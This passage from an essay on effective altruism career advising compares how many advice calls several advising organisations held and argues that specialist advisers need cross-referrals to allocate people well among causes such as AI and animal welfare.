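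Animal Advocacy Careers held 100 advice calls in 2024, compared with 1,317 at 80,000 Hours, and aimed for 200 in 2025. When it reported these figures, it knew of eight career changes that had resulted from its advice. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers move into jobs that do more good, ran all its 2025 programmes with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. It also removed some planned career moves from its earlier totals because they had never happened.

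These totals can't directly test the second reply. Two hundred people moving into AI and fifty into animal welfare could be a good division of labour or a bad one. To tell which, an adviser would have to record each person's best options, estimate how much they would achieve in each, and later find out who took the jobs that person turned down. Collecting this information for even a small sample of people with good offers in two causes would be more informative than another total.

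### Specialised advisers as a division of labour

Defenders can reply that advisers, like workers, do more good by specialising. 80,000 Hours says a small team does better by learning a few problems properly, and that on many others it could do little more than write an article or two and refer readers to better-informed groups. Someone who wants to work on farm animal welfare may get better advice from a specialist than 80,000 Hours ever offered.

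This works well for people who already know which cause they should work on, but less well for Ana. An AI specialist can see that she is a little better than Ben at AI work, but has less reason to know that Ben would do badly in biosecurity, which is the reason to send Ana there instead. If she speaks only to a biosecurity specialist, she may learn how much she is needed in that field but not that Ben could do the AI job almost as well.

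Specialists can solve this by talking to each other and referring people elsewhere. Probably Good says it has worked with 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and other organisations. If 80,000 Hours sends promising AI candidates to other advisers when another cause needs them more, and not just people it thinks unsuited to AI, the advisers can help allocate people among causes, as wages do in a market. The number of strong candidates it refers this way would be better evidence for the second reply than the number of organisations offering advice.
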